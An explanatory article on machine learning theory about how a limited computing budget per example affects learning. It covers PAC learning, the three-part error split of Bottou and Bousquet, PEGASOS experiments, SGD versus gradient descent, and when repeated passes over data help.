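# Learning with limited computation per example: when more computing power changes what can be learned

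## What does a limit on computation per example mean?

In machine learning theory, learning with limited computation per example concerns programs that cannot do as much computing as they would need on every example, because the data arrive quickly, time is short, or other programs share the machine. An example is one unit of data, usually an input with its correct label. Learning theorists have traditionally asked how many examples a program needs, and have mostly assumed that it can process every example it receives. Without that assumption, the computing available per example also matters. More of it might make no difference, reduce the error by a constant factor (such as halving it with the same data), or make the error fall faster as examples accumulate. In the extreme case, it might determine whether the program can learn the task at all.

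### Learning tasks and PAC learning

A mail filter takes a message, represented as a list of features (does the text contain the word "prize", is the sender in the address book), and labels it spam or not spam. In this kind of learning task, theorists model the messages as independent draws from an unknown probability distribution. The learner receives some of them with correct labels and must return a rule that labels new messages from the same distribution well.

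No learner can learn reliably while considering every conceivable rule. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a widely used textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), explains that every learner fails on some task that another learner would manage. So the learner's designer fixes a set of candidate rules in advance, called a hypothesis class. One simple class contains the rules that require some features, forbid others and ignore the rest, such as "spam if the message contains 'prize' and the sender is not in the address book". With 20 yes-or-no features and three options for each, this class has 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion.

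The usual standard of success is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in a 1984 paper. "Approximately" means that the learned rule may mislabel a new message with probability at most ε. "Probably" means that the learner may miss that target with probability at most δ, since the messages it receives may be unrepresentative. An algorithm PAC-learns a class if it meets both tolerances whatever the source of the messages and whichever rule in the class produces the true labels. In general neither tolerance can be zero. As Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a learner might have to see every rare case to get the rule exactly right, and it could always receive an unrepresentative sample. When no rule in the class is perfect, as is often the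 case, theorists instead ask for a small excess error, meaning that the learned rule should do at most ε worse on new data than the best rule in the class.

The sample complexity of a class is the number of examples a learner needs to meet a given ε and δ. For a finite class a short argument gives a bound. Suppose the learner returns any rule that agrees with all m of its examples. A particular bad rule, one with error above ε, agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). A class H cannot contain more than |H| bad rules, |H| being its size, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

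m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the 3.5 billion rules above, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 250 examples.

Many classes are infinite, and this formula is no use for them. Theorists measure such a class by its VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. According to the bounds in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to the VC dimension, up to a factor that is logarithmic in 1/ε. For example, the rules "spam if the message has at least a words", one for each number a, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single message either label, but given two messages of different lengths, none of them calls the shorter one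 spam and the longer one not spam. Linear rules, which add up d weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, have VC dimension d + 1. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) works through both cases.

### Running time

The 250 examples are enough to single out a good rule, but the learner still has to find it among 3.5 billion. The running time is the amount of work this takes. Computer scientists count it in basic operations, as a function of the problem size n, so that it does not depend on the speed of a particular machine. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and this is what theorists usually mean by "efficient".

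Servedio's first illustration is an efficient method for learning the mail rules. The learner starts with a rule that requires and forbids every feature at once. Whenever a spam message comes in, the learner deletes every condition that the message violates, and it ignores messages that are not spam. With n features, this takes about 2n checks per message, and the learner never revisits a message. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider the opposite extreme, the class of all C++ programs up to 1,000 bits long. About 100,000 examples would be enough to pick out a program whose error is within 0.1 of the best, but the search would have to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Valiant's definition therefore required polynomial running time as well as a modest number of examples. On some tasks between these two extremes, every known efficient learner needs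 more examples than a learner with unlimited time would. Theorists call this difference the computational-statistical gap.

Much of modern machine learning relies on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the numbers that make up a model, called its parameters. At each step, SGD computes a small change to the parameters that would reduce the error on one example or a small batch, makes that change and moves on to the next example or batch. According to *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017), a step takes on the order of d operations for a model with d parameters, compared with nd for a method that uses all n examples in each step. One run through all the available examples is called a pass, and a learner may make many passes if there is enough time.

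### The assumption that every example gets processed

In the PAC model, the learner decides when the next example comes. Servedio's definition includes an "example oracle", which returns one labelled example per call. The learner makes at most m calls and runs for at most time t in total. No examples accumulate between calls, so an algorithm that takes an hour over each example just finishes later. According to Zhou (2023), in *Learnability with Time-Sharing Computational Resource Concerns*, conventional theories share this premise, assuming explicitly or implicitly that "all received data can be handled".

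Experimenters have often assumed the same. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) noted in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* that evaluations of continual learning, in which a model keeps training on data that change over time, typically put no limit on training time or computation. They give the example of a model that screens tweets for misinformation and hate speech while also learning from them. Roughly 350,000 tweets arrive per minute. If the model needs ten minutes to train on one minute's worth, about 3.1 million more tweets arrive before it finishes, and an out-of-date version of the model has to judge them.

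### Operations per example

The limit itself is a division. Suppose a machine can devote S operations per second to learning, and λ examples arrive per second. After T seconds the machine has done ST operations and received λT examples, so it has had

S/λ operations per example,

whatever T is. A learner that spends on average no more than this on each example keeps up. One that spends more falls further behind every second, and since it can store only so many waiting examples, at some point it has to drop some. Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, use the same budget for examples that come in small batches. They divide the operations a method needs per batch by the operations available between one batch and the next, and call the ratio ρ. A method with ρ at or below 1 keeps pace. Above 1, it skips on average ρ − 1 batches for each one it trains on.

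A limit on computation per example differs from a limit on total time. Someone with a stored collection of examples and one night of computing can do a lot of work on a few examples or a little on all of them. A second night doubles the computation available per example. If the examples arrive in a stream, a second night also doubles the number of examples, so the computation available for each stays the same.

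A deadline differs from the other limits because it fixes when the answer must be ready. If the machine runs only one task, a deadline limits total time. If several tasks share the machine, the number of operations each gets before its deadline depends on how the operator divides the machine's time among them. All these limits can apply at once, for example when a mail filter has to learn from live traffic and be ready by Monday.

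A data stream does not by itself make computation scarce. If a thermometer reports once a minute, a machine doing 10⁹ operations per second can do 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per reading, more than most methods could use. *Learning from Data Streams*, a 2022 overview, criticises the habit of treating scarce computing as part of the definition of a data stream, and recommends that researchers state precisely what resources they assume.

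If the same machine, running at 10⁹ operations per second, receives 1,000 mail messages per second, its budget is 10⁶ operations per message. If the filter is a linear rule with one weight for each of d = 2,000 features, an SGD update takes about d operations, so the machine could do about 500 updates for every message that arrives. It might repeat the update on the new message or go back to old ones.

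A more thorough method is recursive least squares. It keeps a d-by-d table of how the features vary together and uses the table to correct all the weights after each example. This takes on the order of d² operations per example, according to *Streaming Operator Inference for Model Reduction of Large-Scale Dynamical Systems* (2026), and the method does not have to store past examples. (The exact count is a multiple of d², but the arithmetic here ignores the multiplier, as it does for SGD.) With 2,000 features, d² is 4 million operations. The machine can process only 250 of the 1,000 messages that arrive each second, or 25%. In the notation of Arockiaraj and colleagues, ρ is 4, and the learner skips three messages for each one it uses.

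Both updates run in polynomial time, so a theorist would call both efficient. On this stream, however, the computation available per example is 500 times what one update needs and a quarter of what the other needs. Polynomial time is defined so that the difference between d and d² doesn't matter, but with a fixed budget per example, that difference may determine whether the learner can use an update at all.

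The 25% is an example of what Zhou calls data throughput, written η, which is the share of arriving data that a learner can process in time. If each processed example takes c operations, then η is S/(λc), capped at 100%. In his example, a learner starts at η = 50%, drops to 25% when the volume of data doubles, and returns to 50% when the computing resources then double. η is part of his framework for scheduling several learning tasks on one machine.

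η does not measure how much computation a filter does on each message it processes. A filter that does one SGD update per message and a filter that does 500 both have η = 100%, although the second does 500 times the work. Their computation per example, meaning the total operations used for learning divided by the number of examples received, is 2,000 for the first and a million for the second. It is also a million for the least-squares filter, which uses 4 million operations on each message it processes but processes only one in four. The same computation per example can therefore mean 500 SGD updates on every message or one least-squares update on a quarter of them, and there is no obvious reason why the two filters should learn equally well.

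### What a learner can do when it falls behind

The most direct remedy is to increase S. In *Scaling-up Distributed Processing of Data Streams for Machine Learning*, Nokleby, Raja and Bajwa (2020) describe how adding machines can lift a system out of what they call the compute-limited regime, where the machines cannot finish one batch before the next arrives. Adding machines works until they take too long to exchange their results. If S and λ are fixed, a learner whose update requires too much computation can skip examples, do less work on each, or use a smaller model.

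The least-squares filter skips messages when it learns. It labels all 1,000 messages per second using its latest weights, but learns from only 250 of them. How much this hurts depends on what the other 750 contain. For instance, Nokleby and colleagues warn that thinning out a series of sensor readings loses the fast variations in the signal.

Doing less work on each example could mean switching to SGD, which easily fits the computation budget but adjusts the weights more crudely. Approaches can also be combined. The system that Arockiaraj and colleagues built for image streams adds every batch to a set of running totals and computes its final classifying layer from them. This takes little extra computation, because the model has to process the images anyway to label them. Training the rest of the network takes more computation, so the system trains it on a random selection of recent images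 and sets the size of that selection to fit the budget.

A smaller model needs less computation for the same update. If the mail filter drops half its features, d falls to 1,000 and d² to 10⁶, which is exactly the limit, so the least-squares update keeps up with every message. In a neural network, engineers can get part of the same saving by freezing some layers and training only the others. Both changes narrow the hypothesis class. The best rule on 1,000 features may be worse than the best rule on 2,000, and if it is, training on more messages will not make up the difference.

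## Is a learner short of data or short of time?

A mail filter may fall short of the best possible one for three reasons. Its class of rules may be too narrow, it may have seen too few messages, or it may have run out of time before finding the best weights for the messages it saw. In their 2008 conference paper *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet wrote a learner's excess error as the sum of these three shortfalls and asked how small that sum can get when both examples and computing time are limited.

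### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Suppose the best filter anyone could build mislabels 1% of new messages, because some messages are ambiguous. The best linear rule on the 1,000 remaining features mislabels 3%. The learner has only a limited collection of messages, so it cannot identify that rule. The rule that does best on the collection mislabels 3.5% of new messages. Finding that rule takes a long calculation, so the learner stops early and returns one that mislabels 3.7%.

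The excess error is 2.7 percentage points. Bottou and Bousquet measure it relative to the best possible rule of any kind, not just the best rule in the class. The choice of class contributes 2 points (approximation error), the limited number of examples contributes 0.5 (estimation error), and the unfinished calculation contributes 0.2 (optimization error).

Theorists had long studied the tradeoff between approximation and estimation error. A larger class contains better rules, but the learner needs more examples to tell them apart. Bottou and Bousquet added the optimization term. A learner chooses its weights by making its training error (its error on the examples it has) small, but training error is only an estimate of the error on new data. If the estimate is off in the second decimal place, there is little point in minimising it to the tenth. So they let the learner stop once its training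 error is within some tolerance ρ of the minimum.

### Which limit comes first

The learner now has three things to choose: the class, the number n of examples to use, and ρ. Bottou and Bousquet's problem is to choose them so that the sum of the three errors is as small as possible, subject to

n ≤ n_max and running time ≤ T_max.

A learner short of time can leave some examples unused, so the number it uses is a choice. A tighter tolerance takes more time, and for most algorithms a larger class and more examples also take more time.

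A learner is data-limited if it runs out of examples before it runs out of time. It can then use every example and make ρ tiny, which leaves only the tradeoff between approximation and estimation. If time runs out first, the learner is compute-limited. Some examples go unused, and time spent reducing ρ leaves less time for new examples. Bottou and Bousquet call these two cases small-scale and large-scale learning. The size of the dataset does not determine which case applies. A learner that receives one thermometer reading a minute is data-limited even after years of readings, while the least-squares filter that skips three messages out of four is compute-limited from the first second.

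A learner that is short of data can become short of time as its dataset grows. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) tracked this in insurance pricing models trained on growing fractions of the same data. On 5% of the data, extra computation hardly reduced the error, with an exponent of 0.0066 linking the two. On all of the data the exponent was 0.058, almost nine times as large. For two of the model types, larger networks did worse when data were scarce and better when data were plentiful, as the tradeoff between estimation and approximation error would suggest. For language model training, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) distinguishes compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound runs. In model-bound runs, the size of the model limits how far the error can fall.

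### Why the worse optimizer can be the better learner

Bottou and Bousquet used their framework to compare SGD with ordinary gradient descent (GD), which computes each correction from all n examples. They considered linear models with d weights and a convex training error, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

GD's distance from the bottom of the bowl shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so it needs about κ log(1/ρ) steps to come within ρ of the bottom. The condition number κ is the ratio between the bowl's sharpest and gentlest curvature. Each step takes nd operations, for a total of n d κ log(1/ρ). Each SGD step takes only d operations but goes in a noisy direction, and SGD's distance from the bottom shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t steps. It needs about νκ²/ρ steps, where ν measures the noise, for a total of d ν κ²/ρ operations, which does not include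 the number of examples n.

For the mail filter with d = 2,000 weights and a million stored messages, suppose that κ = 10 and ν = 2,000. In the favourable case, the estimation error is on the order of (d/n) ln(n/d), or about 0.012, so there is little point in a tolerance much below 0.01. At ρ = 0.01, GD needs 46 steps, or 9 × 10¹⁰ operations, and SGD needs 20 million steps, or 4 × 10¹⁰ operations. These counts leave out constant factors, so only their rough sizes matter. If the goal were to minimise the training error to within one part in a million, GD would need three times as many operations as before and SGD 10,000 times as many, which would make SGD over a thousand times slower than GD.

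If there are 100 million messages and the tolerance stays at 0.01, GD needs a hundred times as many operations. SGD still needs 4 × 10¹⁰ operations and uses only a fifth of the messages.

Bottou and Bousquet compare the two as learners by choosing the tolerance and number of examples that let each reach a given excess error ε fastest, ignoring approximation error. The results depend on an exponent α, between ½ and 1, that describes how quickly estimation error falls as the number of examples grows.

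| Method | Time to bring training error within ρ of its minimum | Time to reach excess error ε |
|---|---|---|
| GD | n d κ log(1/ρ) | (d² κ / ε^(1/α)) · log²(1/ε) |
| SGD | d ν κ² / ρ | d ν κ² / ε |

When α is ½, halving ε at least quadruples GD's time but only doubles SGD's, so SGD learns at a faster rate. When α is 1, both times double, ignoring logarithms, and the comparison depends on the constants. If ν is about equal to d, as in the example, GD takes log²(1/ε)/κ times as long as SGD. At ε = 0.001, log² is about 48, so SGD is about 5 times faster than GD if κ is 10 and about 20 times slower if κ is 1,000. Bottou and Bousquet warn that these constants matter a great deal in practice. They also consider a version of SGD that corrects each step for the curvature of the bowl. The correction removes κ from the bound and raises the number of operations per step from d to d², but the time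 still grows as 1/ε.

SGD's time does not depend on α because SGD can do two different jobs. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), an overview of how training noise affects learning, distinguishes them. When SGD runs over a stored collection of examples, it is a slow way to minimise the training error. If every step uses a new example, however, each correction is an unbiased estimate of the one that would reduce the error on new data. SGD then reduces that error directly, without the estimation error that comes from using a fixed collection.

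### Can extra examples save time?

With a fixed time budget, then, extra examples can lower the error. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, asked whether they can also reduce the time needed to reach a fixed error. If a learner reaches 5% error in an hour using a thousand examples, then given ten thousand it can ignore nine thousand and still finish in an hour, but it might be able to use them to finish sooner.

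They studied the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier. The SVM's penalty on an example is zero if the example lies on the correct side of the threshold by a safe margin, and otherwise grows steadily with the shortfall. Training also penalizes the size of the weights w, through a term (λ/2)‖w‖², to discourage fitting the training examples too closely. Their algorithm, PEGASOS, is a form of SGD for this problem. As with SGD in general, the time it needs to reach a given training accuracy does not grow with the number of examples.

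Let w₀ be some good rule with weights of size ‖w₀‖, and let the goal be an error at most ε above that of w₀. After time T on m examples, leaving out constants and logarithms, PEGASOS exceeds the error of w₀ by at most

d/(λT) + (λ/2)‖w₀‖² + 1/(λm).

These terms come from the unfinished optimization, the charge on large weights and the limited examples. A larger λ shrinks the outer terms and raises the middle one. With the best λ, the sum comes to about ‖w₀‖ · (√(d/T) + c/√m), for some constant c. Setting this equal to ε and solving for T gives the running time:

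T(m; ε) ∝ d / (ε/‖w₀‖ − c/√m)².

The learner has an error allowance of ε. Limited examples account for part of it, and the rest is available for optimization error. With m₀ = c²‖w₀‖²/ε² examples, nothing is left for optimization error and the time needed is infinite, so m₀ is the statistical limit according to the bound. With unlimited examples, the whole allowance is available for optimization error, and the time falls to a floor proportional to d‖w₀‖²/ε². With r times m₀ examples, the time is 1/(1 − 1/√r)² times the floor.

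| Examples, as a multiple of the statistical limit | Total time, as a multiple of the floor | Computation per example (1 = the amount at four times the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 121 | 100 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.012 |

At 1.21 times the limit, the error from having too few examples uses up ten elevenths of the allowance, which leaves one eleventh for optimization. Optimization time grows with the inverse square of that share, so it takes 11² = 121 times as long as it would with the whole allowance. Increasing the number of examples to four times the limit cuts the time by a factor of about thirty, and a further increase to a hundred times the limit cuts it by only a little more than a factor of three.

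The last column is total time divided by the number of examples. In these units, a learner with a fixed budget of B per example needs (1 + 1/√B)² times the statistical limit, which is 1.21 times for B = 100 and 121 times for B = 0.01. This multiple does not depend on ε. So for linear classifiers, according to this bound, a tighter limit on computation per example multiplies the number of examples needed by a constant but does not change the rate of learning, and halving the error takes four times as many examples with any B.

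The saving in time depends on an algorithm whose steps do not take longer as the dataset grows. The SVM solver SVM-Perf takes time proportional to the number of examples, m, to reach a given accuracy. Its time bound falls until m is four times the statistical limit, then rises because each extra example lengthens every step. For methods like the one in SVM-Light, which take time proportional to m², the best number of examples is barely above the limit.

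### The experiments on CCAT and CoverType

Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro then tested whether PEGASOS behaves this way on two large real datasets, since a bound that leaves out constants cannot show whether it does. CCAT has 804,414 Reuters news articles described by 47,236 word features, about 75 of which are non-zero in a typical article. CoverType has 581,012 records of land parcels with 54 features. For each training set size, they counted the PEGASOS steps needed to reach a target error just above the best achievable. On CCAT, the best achievable error was 5.05% of articles misclassified, and the targets ranged from 5.1% to 5.35%.

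The number of steps fell as the training set grew. Close to the statistical limit, 10 to 20% more examples cut the running time about fivefold. The formula gives drops of a similar size. Going from 1.21 to 1.44 times the limit, or 19% more examples, reduces the time from 121 to 36 times the floor. On CoverType, a fourfold increase in examples cut the time about tenfold.

SVM-Light instead got slower with more data. It took 1,371 seconds to reach 5.25% error on CCAT with 330,000 examples and 4.4 hours with 700,000, almost twelve times as long for about twice the data. SVM-Perf also slowed down on large training sets, though on CoverType it first sped up a little just past the limit, consistent with its bound.

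Some of this saving depends on how the experiment was set up. The targets were so close to the best achievable error that the learner was always near its statistical limit, where extra examples help most. With a looser target, the saving would be smaller. The experimenters also chose λ using the test data, which they admit is "slightly cheating". However, they used one value for many random training sets of the same size, so they could not tune it to any one set. A practitioner would need additional time to find a good λ.

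### When extra examples save no time

For PEGASOS, more time can make up for fewer examples, and more examples can make up for less time. The combinations of the two that just reach a given error form a smooth curve. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro contrast this with a hypothetical "L"-shaped curve, in which the learner needs a minimum number of examples and a minimum time, and having more of one doesn't reduce how much of the other it needs.

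An L-shaped curve arises when one pass over the examples is enough to get very close to the best rule for those examples. The learner then needs only as many examples as the statistical limit requires, and the time to go through them once. For example, after one pass the least-squares filter holds the weights that minimise the squared error on everything it has processed. If 100,000 messages are enough, it needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations (100,000 updates of 4 million each), whether the store holds 100,000 messages or ten million.

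The two curves imply different choices for someone who is short of time. With PEGASOS, it may be worth collecting more examples just to finish sooner, but with the least-squares filter, the only ways to finish sooner are to use a faster machine or a method that needs less computation.

A learner with a large surplus of data can also get more out of it by changing the method. Near the PEGASOS floor, further examples bring almost no benefit. Chandrasekaran and Jordan (2012), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation*, studied recovering a signal from noisy measurements. As the measurements accumulate, the statistician can switch to a cruder estimator that takes less computation and still keep the error under control. In their examples, according to *On statistics, computation and scalability* (2013), the faster methods seemed to match the slower ones with "not very many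 additional data points". The idea that extra examples might allow faster learning is older than either 2008 paper. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) traces it to Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, who built a learning task in which fast learners need far more examples than slow ones, provided that certain codes are hard to break. Bottou and Bousquet, and then Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro, brought this tradeoff into the analysis of methods in everyday use.

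### How far the argument reaches

Both 2008 papers compare upper bounds. An upper bound on GD's time guarantees that GD will finish by then, but GD might finish much sooner. Both papers also deal with convex problems, and Bottou and Bousquet's comparison holds the class of rules fixed.

Proofs that GD really can be slow came later. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, dropped the assumption that the bowl is smooth and constructed convex problems on which GD needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to come within ε of the best error on new data. SGD needs 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, and again ignoring constants, SGD takes 100 steps on 100 examples. GD takes 10,000 steps and goes through all 100 examples each time, a million corrections' worth of work. So in the worst case SGD's advantage is much larger than Bottou and Bousquet's table suggests.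 These are specially built problems, though, in which the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of examples. (Livni has since proved a similar lower bound with far fewer weights.)

Bottou and Bousquet's advice to the data-limited learner has held up less well. They reasoned that a learner with plenty of time can make the optimization error insignificant, so that its performance depends only on the statistics. In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) constructed convex problems with m examples and 6m weights where this reasoning fails. With probability at least one half, every rule whose training error is within about 1/m^(3/2) of the minimum has an error on new data that stays large as m grows. SGD, which never gets that close to the minimum, learns the same problems with an excess error of about 1/√m. In the three-part split, the optimization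 error is negative here, because the unfinished calculation gives a better rule than the finished one. Bottou and Bousquet's analysis excludes such cases because it keeps the number of weights fixed as the number of examples grows. In practice, a learner can avoid the problem with little extra computation by stopping early or by penalizing large weights as an SVM does.

When examples are scarce, neither SGD nor GD is always the better choice. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares one-pass SGD with GD on the same number of examples, with GD run for as long as is best. On a large class of problems, in which the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and steadily less in the others, GD's excess error is never more than a constant factor above SGD's and is sometimes far below it. The paper also constructs problems on which SGD is far better. Still,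 a learner short of data but not of time will often do well to run GD and stop it at the right moment.

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the evidence for neural networks is mixed. For very wide networks, which behave much like linear models during training, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that SGD reaches the best possible rate of learning with fewer gradient computations than GD. This extends Bottou and Bousquet's conclusion, but only to networks wide enough for the theory to apply.

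Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, studied the nonconvex problem of finding a hidden direction in d dimensions when each label is the square of the input's component along that direction, capped at some maximum. One-pass SGD needs on the order of d log d examples. GD needs on the order of d, and with a squared-error loss about log d steps are enough. At d operations per example per step, both methods do about d² log d operations. GD does log d times as much work on each example but needs log d times fewer examples, so the choice between them could depend on whether examples or storage are scarcer.

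There is a similar tradeoff between data and computation in deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and the designer chooses how many updates to make for each new piece of experience. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), raising this ratio reduced the experience needed to reach a given score but, along the useful part of the range, increased the total computation. The tradeoff followed a regular curve that could be fitted in advance, so the designer could choose a ratio to suit a limited supply of data or computation. This is close to what Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro found for SVMs, except that here the designer sets the computation per example directly.

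Later theory no longer fixes the class and makes the size of the model part of the choice. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses a simplified model of training where the approximation error falls as a power of the model's size. If only the number of examples is limited, the best size is infinite. If the total computation is limited, a larger model leaves less computation for examples, so the learner has to choose the size, the number of examples and the learning rate together. Bottou and Bousquet wrote down this full problem in 2008 but then set the choice of class aside. For deep networks, much of it is still unsolved. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same three-part split to review the field, and describe a large body of work that assumes zero optimization error. The guarantees they present that cover all three errors at once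 are for a special design made of many small networks side by side.

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the 2008 picture of PEGASOS's falling curve. It describes tasks on which neural networks learn faster from fewer examples. In one, the input is a list of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of six of them. The network has to learn which six. A small network trained by GD on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000 steps. Trained on a random 16,384 of them, it took 1,500 steps, and each step needed 1/64 as much computation, so the total computation fell about a hundredfold.

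Part of that saving is expected, because each GD step takes less computation when there are fewer examples. The fall in the number of steps is harder to explain, because in the convex analysis extra examples only loosen the accuracy that the optimizer has to reach. Liu and colleagues trace it to accidental imbalances in a small dataset, which make the network's last layer grow sooner and so speed up learning in the first. Training on random labels gave a comparable head start, and setting the starting weights or the learning rate separately for each layer removed much of the gap. This suggests that training on the large dataset is slow because of the usual training setup, and that a better-tuned network would lose less by using it. Having more examples still never hurts a learner that is free to ignore them, but on these tasks it does best to ignore most of them at first and go over the rest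 many times.

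## What does a learner gain by going over the same examples again?

A second pass over the same examples takes as much computing as the first and supplies no new examples. Practitioners usually make several passes anyway because they find that this lowers the error on unseen data. The classical theory of SGD suggests that one pass is as good as any number, which is true for some tasks but not others.

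### When one pass is enough

Suppose the mail filter has to predict a number, such as how many seconds the user will spend on a message, and its penalty is the square of its error. This is least-squares regression. SGD makes one pass over n examples and returns the average of all the weights it went through. Its excess error is then at most about

σ²d/n + ‖w*‖²/(γn),

where d is the number of features, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, w* is the best set of weights and γ is the step size, which sets how far each correction moves the weights.

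The first term comes from the noise. Further passes can't remove it, because even the weights that best fit the n examples have an excess error of about σ²d/n. The second term comes from starting with all the weights at zero, and further passes shrink it. But both terms fall in proportion to 1/n, so the extra passes improve only the constant factor. With 2,000 features and a million messages, the first term is 0.2% of the noise variance.

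With 2,000 features and 1,000 messages, the first term is twice the noise variance, and the bound is too loose to be useful. Many models have more features than examples. For these, *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) replaces d with two numbers that describe the task in more detail, and shows that one pass is sometimes far from enough.

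### Features that barely vary

Any set of features can be rewritten as a list of uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. The variance along the i-th direction is about 1/i^α, so a larger α means that the variance drops faster. This α is unrelated to the one in Bottou and Bousquet's table. The number r describes how simple the target is. If r is ½ or more, the best weights have a moderate size. The closer r is to zero, the more the target depends on directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

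These directions are a problem for SGD because each correction is proportional to the input. If the inputs barely vary along a direction, SGD barely corrects the weight there, and with the largest stable step size it needs about 1/v steps to learn a direction with variance v. After t steps it has therefore learned about t^(1/α) directions. Its excess error has two parts, leaving out constants:

- the part of the target that lies in directions it has not reached, about t^(−2r);
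- the noise it has picked up in the directions it has reached, about t^(1/α)/n.

In a single pass, t equals n. If noise is the larger part of the error after that pass, smaller steps can balance the two parts, and one pass is optimal. If the unreached part is larger, smaller steps would increase the error. This happens when r < (α − 1)/(2α), and Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues call such problems hard. On a hard problem, the error after one pass falls only as n^(−2r).

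A learner with more time can keep going over the same examples until the noise catches up. Setting the two parts equal gives t = n^(α/(2rα+1)) steps, and an error that falls as

n^(−2rα/(2rα+1)).

The number of passes, t/n, grows with n, so a larger dataset needs more passes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

### Ten thousand examples or a hundred million

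As an example of a hard problem, let x be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the label be −1 if x is below ½ and 1 if above, plus some noise. The features are sine and cosine waves in x. Waves of frequency i are scaled down by 1/i², so their variance is about 1/i⁴ and α is 4. A sudden jump is difficult to build from smooth waves. Frequency i accounts for about 1/i² of it, which gives r = 1/8, well below the threshold of 3/8 for a hard problem.

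Suppose the target error is 0.01. The frequencies above 100 account for about 1/100 of the jump, so the learner has to learn the frequencies up to the hundredth. The hundredth has variance 10⁻⁸, so learning it takes about 10⁸ steps.

With one step per example, the learner needs 10⁸ examples, which matches the one-pass rate, since n^(−1/4) is 0.01 when n is 10⁸. The noise part of the error is then only 10⁻⁶, so the examples contain enough information for a much better predictor than the learner finds in one pass.

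With repeated passes, the rate is n^(−1/2), and 10⁴ examples are enough. The learner goes over them 10⁴ times, which again takes 10⁸ steps. These figures come from the bounds with every constant set to one, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| SGD steps per example | Examples needed for an error of 0.01 | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| 100 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 10,000 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

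A limit on computation per example therefore increases the number of examples this learner needs but doesn't change its total computation. If a stream delivers one example in the time each step takes, reusing examples saves no time, because 10⁸ examples will arrive while the learner takes 10⁸ steps. If each label requires an hour of an expert's time, the project is possible with 10⁴ examples but not with 10⁸.

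Limiting the computation per example also changes how quickly the error falls as the dataset grows. For the linear classifiers of Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro, halving the error took four times as many examples whatever the computational budget. Here that holds only if the number of passes can grow with the dataset. With any fixed number of steps per example, halving the error takes sixteen times as many examples. Allowing 100 steps per example instead of one reduces the number of examples needed a hundredfold, but the error still falls as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples.

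Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues tested the predicted number of passes on artificial problems of this kind, with the number of examples, n, between 100 and 1,000. For two easy problems (α of 1.5 and 2), the best number of steps grew in proportion to n, so a fixed number of passes was enough. For two hard problems (α of 2.5 and 3), the best number of steps grew faster, close to the predicted n^1.25 and n^1.5. At α = 3, ten times the data therefore requires about three times as many passes. Taking more than the best number of steps raised the error on new data.

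They also fitted a linear model to MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and again the best number of passes rose with the number of examples. This is weaker support because they estimated α at 1.7 and r at 0.18, just below the threshold of about 0.2, so the formula predicts only about 13% more passes for ten times the data.

The claim that n^(−2rα/(2rα+1)) is the best possible rate also requires a condition on how large the features can get relative to their variance. The jump example lies exactly on the boundary of this condition. Beyond the boundary, several passes still improve on the best rate known for one pass, but the optimal rate is unknown.

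### When a repeated example is as good as a new one

The table implies that a step on an old example does as much good as a step on a new one, up to a point. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, proved this for models of limited size. Their model has M weights, each attached to a random mixture of the original features, and the inputs are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve). On hard problems, the excess error after L steps is on the order of

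M^(−2rα) + L^(−2r),

as long as L stays below n^(α/(2rα+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples does not appear in the formula. A learner that goes over n examples k times does as well as one that goes once over kn examples. Experimenters have reported something similar for language models and a handful of passes. On easy problems, Lin and colleagues found that extra passes did not improve the rate.

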